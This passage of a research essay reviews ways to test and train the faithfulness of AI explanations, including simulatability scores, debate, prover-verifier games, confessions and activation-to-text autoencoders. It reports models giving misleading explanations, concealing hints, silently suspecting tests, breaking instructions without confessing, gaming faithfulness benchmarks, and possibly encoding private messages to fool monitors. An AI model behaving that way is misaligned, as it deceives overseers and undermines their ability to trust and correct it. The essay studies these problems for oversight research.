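|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing had a value of 0, so people who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their ratings straight after the conversation did not reflect this. The second assistant was also more truthful on general tests unrelated to shopping. It averaged 0.50 on one set of tests for invented information, compared with 0.43 for the first assistant and 0.44 for the original model.

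Models trained to persuade can also become more honest if the reward accounts for how they persuade. Wei and colleagues got the best results by telling the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable, training it briefly on honest examples, and subtracting points for dishonest tactics. Training the models to detect invented claims did not, on its own, reliably make them more honest.

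## Scoring explanations by whether they predict the system's behaviour

In the loan case, anyone who resubmits the form with a different address can find out that the postcode mattered, whatever they think of the letter. Researchers can score explanations similarly, by running the system on related inputs and comparing its answers with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. Identical letters from two lenders that decide differently can then get different scores.

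### Measuring the gain in prediction

Chen and colleagues measured how often readers correctly inferred a system's other answers from its explanation. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because readers might have guessed many of the answers anyway. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation.

In this test, a *reference model* answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a *counterfactual*, which is a similar question with some details changed. A *predictor* sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the reference model will answer the counterfactual. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is

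NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have risen. An NSG of 100% means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0% means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made prediction worse.

Suppose a predictor knows that the lender refused one applicant and has to predict the lender's decisions on 100 similar applications. It gets 70 right without a letter and 94 right with the letter that gives the postcode as the reason, so that letter's NSG is (0.94 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 80%. With the letter that gives income as the reason, it might get 76 right, because people across the river tend to earn more. That letter's NSG would be 20%, although income played no part in any of the decisions.

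If all 100 applications came from the applicant's street, the system would refuse every one. A predictor that relied on the income letter would wrongly expect the system to approve the high earners. Its accuracy might fall from 70% to 61%, which gives an NSG of −30%. The score therefore depends heavily on which related inputs the researchers choose.

The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, and the questions are about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave soon. The paired records differ in at most two features. The researchers used existing records because editing a single detail can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The seventh dataset consists of generated dilemmas about self-driving cars.

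The researchers tested 18 reference models in January 2026 and averaged the results over five predictors. The table shows some of the models.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest NSG) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest NSG) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
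| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. Scores varied more between subjects, from an average of 43% on questions about diabetes to 6% on the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30% on the dilemmas.

No explanation can make prediction perfect if a model answers the same question differently on different runs. For two of the models, the researchers estimated the highest possible NSG given this randomness: 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

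### What the explanations added

All five predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations would help people. The gain also depended on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, from 79.4% to 84.2%. By the formula above, the NSG was about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

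Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. When the reference model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation might reduce these errors just by making the original answer look well founded, even if it doesn't describe what led the model to that answer.

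To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictors did better with the model's own explanation in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers conclude that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

That advantage is small. In the same figures, explanations from an outsider that knew only the question and the answer still produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Many of those explanations may have been accurate, since different models may often decide by similar criteria. But most of the score seems to measure how well a sensible guess about the reasons fits the system, and a loan officer who had never seen the lender's software could make such a guess.

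In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasised her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and education. In the counterfactual, where she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's answer when they read that model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

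For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The study calls these explanations highly misleading, although the predictors may already have been wrong before reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and between 6% and 9% for the commercial models.

In one such case, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. It could continue into a barrier and kill four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a principle against actively causing harm and abandoned it after the swap. Both models chose the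 men's deaths each time, which a reader would not have predicted from either explanation.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and mentioned neither race nor marital status, but it reversed the prediction for a black, divorced manager who was otherwise identical. Such omissions were not the typical problem, however. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but no more common when race, sex or age changed. The models apparently had more trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant information than admitting to a bias.

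Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested predictions about longer answers. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they split each of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points. If an explanation said that a news summary should include the key event, human judges checked whether the model's summary of another article included that article's key event. On average, 81% to 89% of the points held for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% held for medical advice.

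These figures aren't compared with predictions made without the explanation. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without help. Limpijankit and colleagues also found that every point held when they included the original explanation in the prompt for the new answer. The model could follow its stated approach, but often didn't unless the prompt included it.

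### Changing the input and checking for a mention

Other tests change one thing in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards particular answers by adding features to prompts, then checked whether the explanations acknowledged those features. Anthropic's experiment with hints and the work by Ferreira and colleagues on forbidden cues use the same method. Because only one thing changes, these tests can identify a cause more precisely than NSG can, but they cover only the causes that researchers think to add. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also points out that newer models increasingly resist planted hints, and that a hint with no effect cannot show how honestly a model would report one that influenced it.

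The change to the input can be as small as one word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the sentence becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late" and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

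Some versions of this test look only at the insertions that changed an answer and count how often the explanation mentions them. A model could get full marks by mentioning every insertion, including those that made no difference. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each prompt, namely whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 50 insertions changed the answer and 50 didn't, and the explanations mentioned 40 of the former and 10 of the latter. The correlation is

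(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6.

Always mentioning the insertion earns no credit, and neither does never mentioning it.

### How these scores can mislead

A system can also score better on tests of faithfulness without its explanations becoming more faithful. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) showed this for explanations that consist of highlighted words, in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*. One standard score, *comprehensiveness*, measures how far a model's confidence in its answer falls when a tester deletes the highlighted words. Another, *sufficiency*, measures how much of that confidence remains when the tester keeps only those words. Hsia and colleagues greatly raised both scores without changing the model's predictions or highlights on ordinary test inputs.

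They exploited the fact that a text with missing words looks different from an ordinary text, so a model can treat the two differently. The lender could similarly make its system approve every form with the income left blank. Real applicants always fill it in, so the decisions and letters they receive would not change. But a tester who deleted the income would see a refusal turn into an approval and conclude that the income letter was faithful.

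Hsia and colleagues also inflated a set of scores called EVAL-X by using highlights that encoded the answer. The code could be as simple as highlighting the first word of a favourable review and the last word of an unfavourable one. EVAL-X was designed to detect this kind of encoding.

NSG should be harder to exploit in this way because most of its questions come from complete, real records. Even so, the researchers found clear signs that a model had recognised the test in six of more than 145,000 explanations, including four in which Gemini 3 Pro identified the diabetes dataset.

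Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally to testing language models by altering their input. A model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so a new answer may not be due to the alteration. It may also react to something trivial, such as a missing comma. And it may answer without using the evidence in the input. Models have continued to classify the sentiment of texts after researchers removed every word that expressed a sentiment.

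Researchers can deal with much of the first two problems by running each input several times and comparing the effect of the alteration with that of trivial ones. If adding a comma changes 8% of answers and changing the postcode changes 40%, the postcode clearly matters. The third problem is harder. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that if deleting the words an explanation credits doesn't change the answer, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But a system might rely on income when the form states it and on the postcode when it doesn't. Deleting the income could then leave the refusal unchanged even though income had caused it.

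Given these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by their *actionability* as well, or whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. For example, a faithful explanation may be too technical for a patient to use, but a language model could put it into plain words. They also suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to assess. A medical system might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

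They describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is too strict for the doctor, who can check the arguments against the patient's results and needs them to be correct, regardless of how the model reached them. It does hold for the loan applicant, who needs to know what would change the decision. Testing actionability would mean following applicants who did what their letters implied and counting how many then got the loan. The income letter would fail this test, no matter how helpful people found it at first.

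### Training on faithfulness scores

Since approval can reward unfaithful explanations, developers might train models on a score for faithfulness instead. Whether ordinary training appears to improve faithfulness depends on the score used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that NSG rose over the later stages of Olmo 3's training, which include DPO. Dhoot found that the same family of models concealed a planted hint more often after DPO. A model may become better at describing how it handles ordinary records and still leave out a hint that led it to a wrong answer.

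*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* trains models directly on a faithfulness score. The researchers ranked the words of each question by their estimated contribution to the model's answer, and again by their estimated contribution to its explanation. They scored the explanation by how well the two rankings agreed. For each question, they sampled five explanations and used the highest- and lowest-scoring as the preferred and rejected texts for DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of commonsense questions, the average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.21, with little change in the accuracy of the answers. Human ratings of plausibility barely moved, so readers would probably not have noticed the change.

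The gains mostly carried over to new sets of questions but largely disappeared when the researchers estimated word importance by a different method. The two main methods chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, though the paper calls the methods' agreement moderate. So training on one method's score gives little reason to expect a better score from the other.

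*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six scores in this way, using three small models and two sets of questions. Four of the scores measure the effect on the answer of a change to the chain of thought: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing the text with meaningless symbols, or paraphrasing it. The fifth compares the importance of input words, as in the previous study. The sixth changes the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" the knowledge behind one step, then checks whether the answer changes.

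Training on one of the four text-altering scores raised another of them in 96 of 144 comparisons, compared with about 72 expected by chance. Training on the unlearning score raised the other scores more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. But the gains were small, averaging 0.020 with DPO on scores that mostly range from −1 to 1.

Some of the scores also conflict. Training on the inserted-mistake score lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. If a chain is faithful, inserting a mistake should change the answer, but changing only the wording should not. A model that becomes more sensitive to its written steps may react to both changes. Sun and colleagues call all six scores proxies, since nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning to check them against.

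In one example, a model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health while arguing that it might not. After training, it chose the same answer and connected it to a fact in the question, that rest is good for health. Most readers would also prefer the second explanation, so training for faithfulness and training for approval can push a model in the same direction.

The training method also affects faithfulness scores. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozak and Giachanou, 2025) compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several outputs for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 56.4% higher on a faithfulness measure based on natural language inference and 29.9% higher on an LLM judge's ratings. GRPO was less stable with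 smaller models. Natural language inference tests whether one text follows from another, so neither score would necessarily detect a letter that cited income when the system had decided by postcode.

Cheah and colleagues used GRPO with a reward that depended on the model's behaviour. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the model's answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The insertions were either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The table gives the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, before and after training on each kind of insertion.

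| | Familiar question sets, before | After | New question sets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random words, Qwen 3 8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Hints, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Hints, Qwen 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The training clearly generalises well to new questions only for Qwen with hints, although Cheah and colleagues draw that conclusion more broadly. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The only notable exception was a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which kind Llama was trained on.

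Part of the improvement may also come from changes in the models' answers. The researchers recorded which insertions mattered to each model before training and didn't update these records as the model changed. The correlation could therefore have risen because the models' decisions moved closer to the old records.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became better at this but still failed to mention the insertion when they explained their answers, so detecting an influence and disclosing it evidently need separate training.

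The reward for mentions has its own weakness, because it can depend on the exact wording of an explanation. In one of the paper's examples, inserting the word "smilingly" into a sentence about a model doing a photo shoot changed Qwen's answer. Before training, Qwen explained that the sentence introduced the idea of smiling, which the original description didn't support. That explanation named the right cause but earned 0, because the automatic check didn't count "smiling" as a mention. After training on hints, Qwen gave almost the same explanation but included the word "smilingly", and earned 1.

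## Methods that help the rater judge accuracy

Running a system on related inputs shows what changes its answers, but somebody has to think of the right inputs, and these tests can't show whether a medical opinion or a long proof is correct. So developers still need people or models to judge explanations. Some researchers have tried to improve those judgements by giving the judge more evidence. Others have changed the reward the system gets for being clear or honest.

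### A stronger overseer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed training AI systems to act in ways that an overseer would approve of. Zhu (2018) explained the proposal in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account. The system also has to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for. The overseer thoroughly examines a random sample of these explanations and imposes a severe penalty if any of them seems subversive. Zhu expected honesty to be the easiest way to pass, and compared the system to a company under audit, whose figures won't add up if it lies about its spending.

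A commenter on the FAQ objected that this proposal judges explanations by how plausible and articulate they are, so truthfulness "will be Goodharted away". A defender of the proposal replied that the overseer is always far more powerful than the system it is training, and that it looks for ways that system might game its judgement. According to the FAQ, the overseer is more powerful because it is made up of many copies of the current system working together, and the new system they train is stronger than one copy but much weaker than the group.

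The reply works only if the overseer has evidence as well as intelligence. Suppose the lender's system gets a reward of 0.7 for the income letter and 0.3 for the truthful postcode letter, a gain of 0.4 for being unfaithful. If the overseer audits one letter in 100 and catches 90% of the unfaithful letters it audits, a penalty above about 44.4 gives honesty the higher expected reward, because 0.01 × 0.9 × 44.4 ≈ 0.4. But an overseer that sees only the letter and the application form catches none of them, so no penalty is large enough. To catch them, the overseer needs to rerun the system, look inside it, or get a warning from someone who has, like the notes Ferreira and colleagues' reward model received about when a cue had mattered.

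Zhu accepted that a system's answers are not guaranteed to match its actual reasoning, and called producing comprehensible accounts of that reasoning a major open problem. If the overseer would accept any of several ways of reasoning at each step, the system may also be able to lead the overseer to almost any conclusion by choosing among them. Zhu called this second problem potentially severe, but thought that more rational people would be harder to mislead in this way.

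### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second AI system argue against the first, so that the judge hears the criticisms as well as the case in favour. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a version of this with questions about science fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and a debate had four steps:

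1. Two language models read the story, and each receives one of the answers to defend.
2. Both write an argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads what the other wrote and replies, until they have completed three rounds.
4. The judge, who can't see the story, reads all the arguments and chooses an answer.

The debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, judges heard from a single adviser, which defended the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

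| Share of right answers chosen | Human judges | Language model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who could read the stories scored 89% in an earlier study, and human judges did almost as well with a debate. The judges could also tell when they were likely to be right. In the 65% of cases where they were at least 75% confident, their accuracy was 94%. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

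Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mostly by best-of-n, with another model picking the draft that seemed most likely to convince a judge. This method selects for approval and does not check truth. When the judge heard from a single adviser, accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they trained a model to win approval. In debates, however, accuracy rose as the models became more persuasive. The debate result was the strongest early evidence that optimising for persuasion can help judges find the truth.

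Simple arithmetic shows how the two results can both be true. Suppose an adviser convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then correct in 80% of the first group of cases and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. If optimisation raises the adviser's success to 95% and 75%, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%, and an adviser that always succeeded would reduce it to 50%. In a debate, the two sides can't both succeed. Khan and colleagues rated persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess, on which the judge's accuracy is

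1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the rating of the model defending the right answer minus the rating of its opponent. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a difference of about 200 points. Adding 100 points to both sides changes nothing, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it helps the side with the right answer more. In a tournament between 20 debaters, it did. Models had higher ratings when they defended right answers, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models.

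The result therefore depends on the assumption that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. The stories suited this assumption because a debater with the right answer could usually find a passage to support it, and the judge could trust the quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Even with verified quotations, human judges sometimes chose the wrong answer, most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

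Other evidence on debate is mixed. According to Khan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of stories and found no benefit from debates between language models. However, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that debates in the 2023 study helped human judges more than a single adviser did. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. In 2025, Palta and colleagues tested two-sided arguments written by one model and found that they narrowed the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers.

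More recent work casts doubt on whether people can easily detect falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths when listeners began with little confidence. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only with listeners who were already confident of the truth. Confidence was a poor safeguard because people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general.

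Those conversations resemble Khan and colleagues' single-adviser setup more than a debate, because no opponent was there to point out errors. They suggest that listeners can't be relied on to notice falsehoods unaided, so a debate's success depends on what the opponent can find and prove. A debater with a false position could make an argument so long that nobody can locate the flaw. If one of 100 steps is wrong and the opponent has time to check five at random, it will miss the error 95% of the time. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Debaters could also quote true passages out of context or exploit the judge's biases. Khan and colleagues found that the order and length of arguments biased language model judges, so they ran each debate in both orders and limited the number of words.

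These experiments concern whether an answer is correct. For a rater to judge whether the lender's letter is faithful, the debaters would have to argue about what caused the refusal. The debater who blames the postcode would need a verified record that the cousin across the river got the loan, or permission to resubmit the form. Without either, the debater who blames income would probably win, because that explanation is more familiar.

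### Prover-verifier games

A debate gives the judge a critic. A developer can also train the system to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that rewarding a model only for correct final answers doesn't achieve this. When they trained a model this way on school maths problems, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and were eventually almost unintelligible. As training went on, people with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

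The alternative is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, its task is to give a right answer convincingly. In the deceptive role, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky", its task is to give a wrong answer convincingly. The verifier scores how likely each solution is to be right, and training alternates between the two models:

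1. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers.
2. They train the prover against this verifier in both roles.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the mixture and train a new verifier from the same starting point as the last one.

The aim is for the verifier to learn from the best deceptions found so far, and for the helpful prover to learn to write solutions that a limited reader can follow. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. The prover's reward is as follows.

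| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role, V′ above 0 | V′ | −V′ |
| Deceptive role, V′ above 0 | −V′ | V′ |
| Either role, V′ at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under the reward in the last row, being convincing matters more than being right. A wrong solution in the helpful role with a V′ of 0.4 gets −0.4, better than the −1 for a right solution that the verifier rates slightly less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot errors.

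With the first reward, the helpful prover's accuracy rose over successive rounds, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were right. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only to give right answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of it may be too high, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. One model could work out the answer and another could turn the working into a readable argument, but that argument might be correct without being faithful to the working. Kirchner and colleagues point out that checking a solution this way ignores how the prover reasoned.

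The deceptive prover also improved, moving from solutions with several obvious mistakes to mostly sound ones with one small flaw, such as translating a phrase in the problem into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of its errors as training went on, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The finding suggests that small models and hurried people overlook similar errors. That similarity makes the small model a useful stand-in for a person, but it also means that a system optimised against the verifier could learn what people miss.

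The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers purely to deceive it and counting the training steps they needed. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size could be fooled until the fourth round of training. One about a hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack after the first round, though the attacks were limited to 8,000 training steps. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could more easily anticipate its mistakes.

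In another version, the researchers gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier, as in ordinary preference training. The verifier still became more robust because it kept learning from new right and wrong solutions. But a pilot study found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions. This is weak evidence that the helpful and deceptive roles matter, as well as the repeated training.

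Every version relied on problems with known answers, so the researchers always knew which solutions should convince the verifier. They would not know this for a medical opinion that nobody can confirm, and the prover could exploit whatever the verifier wrongly accepted. The study also covered only easy maths, and people given more than 45 seconds might have caught more of the deceptive prover's errors.

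### Confessions

In ordinary preference training, a system can lose reward for admitting that it broke an instruction. OpenAI tried to remove this penalty by asking for the admission separately. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report, when asked, any violations of its instructions or policies in its previous response. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes the method as a proof of concept.

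The model first answers and is rewarded as usual. It then writes a *confession*, a second text that is rewarded only for honesty. An admission doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. They argue that a reward for honesty alone should be harder to game than the reward for the main task.

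In the loan case, the system could still earn 0.7 for the income letter, then earn a further reward for confessing that the postcode had decided the outcome. The letter would be no more faithful, since it would still cite income, and only someone who received the confession would learn about the postcode. The method also doesn't discourage the system from using the postcode unless the developer acts on the confession.

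OpenAI reported that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, not of violations, so a model that rarely misbehaves can have a low rate and still leave a large share of its violations unconfessed. If the model had broken its instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it had broken them in a fifth of the cases, it would have failed to confess 22%.

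A confession can also fail because the model doesn't recognise that it has done anything wrong. This problem grew worse as Wei and colleagues trained models to persuade. Rewarding honesty may encourage a model to disclose more of the wrongdoing it can detect without making it better at detecting it.

The greater difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether a confession is honest. A judge can check a confession of using a forbidden solution if the record shows that the model opened the file, but it can't check a confession about the postcode if the record contains only the form and the letter. In such cases the model is rewarded for *seeming* honest, and it might earn that reward by admitting small faults that the judge can verify while leaving out larger ones that it can't. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent alternative. Their argument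 is more convincing for actions that leave traces than for influences on a decision that don't.

### Translating internal activity into text

The remaining approach gives the judge evidence from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents information as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning these activations into ordinary sentences. It uses three copies of the same language model:

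1. The first copy processes a text as usual, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The second copy receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.

The researchers score each description by how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original and train the second and third copies together to improve this score. Nobody rates how convincing the description is. Two lenders' systems that sent identical letters could therefore get different descriptions if their activations differed.

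Anthropic tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. This motivation gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to identify the motivation behind these habits without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when other tools for examining the model's workings were available.

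The descriptions also revealed things that models had not written down. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, 16% of descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data for training. This difference suggests that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere, but the figures don't show how often the descriptions are right.

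Some descriptions are clearly wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model was processing. A reader can catch such an error by looking at the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Generating the descriptions also takes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which requires too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training.

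The reconstruction score is itself a proxy, and training could exploit it. The copy that writes the descriptions and the copy that reads them learn together, so they could start using certain words as a private code. A description could then lead to an accurate reconstruction even though a human reader would take it to mean something else, much as Hsia and colleagues' highlighted words encoded an answer. A high score also doesn't show that the information in an activation affected the decision, since the lender's system might represent both income and postcode but use only one.

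A second risk is that a model trained to produce more acceptable descriptions might learn to represent the same information in a form the method doesn't detect. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect.

Despite these limits, Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Even a description that may be wrong can help an investigator decide what to test. For example, if the descriptions of the lender's system repeatedly mention the neighbourhood, the investigator has a reason to resubmit the form with a different address.
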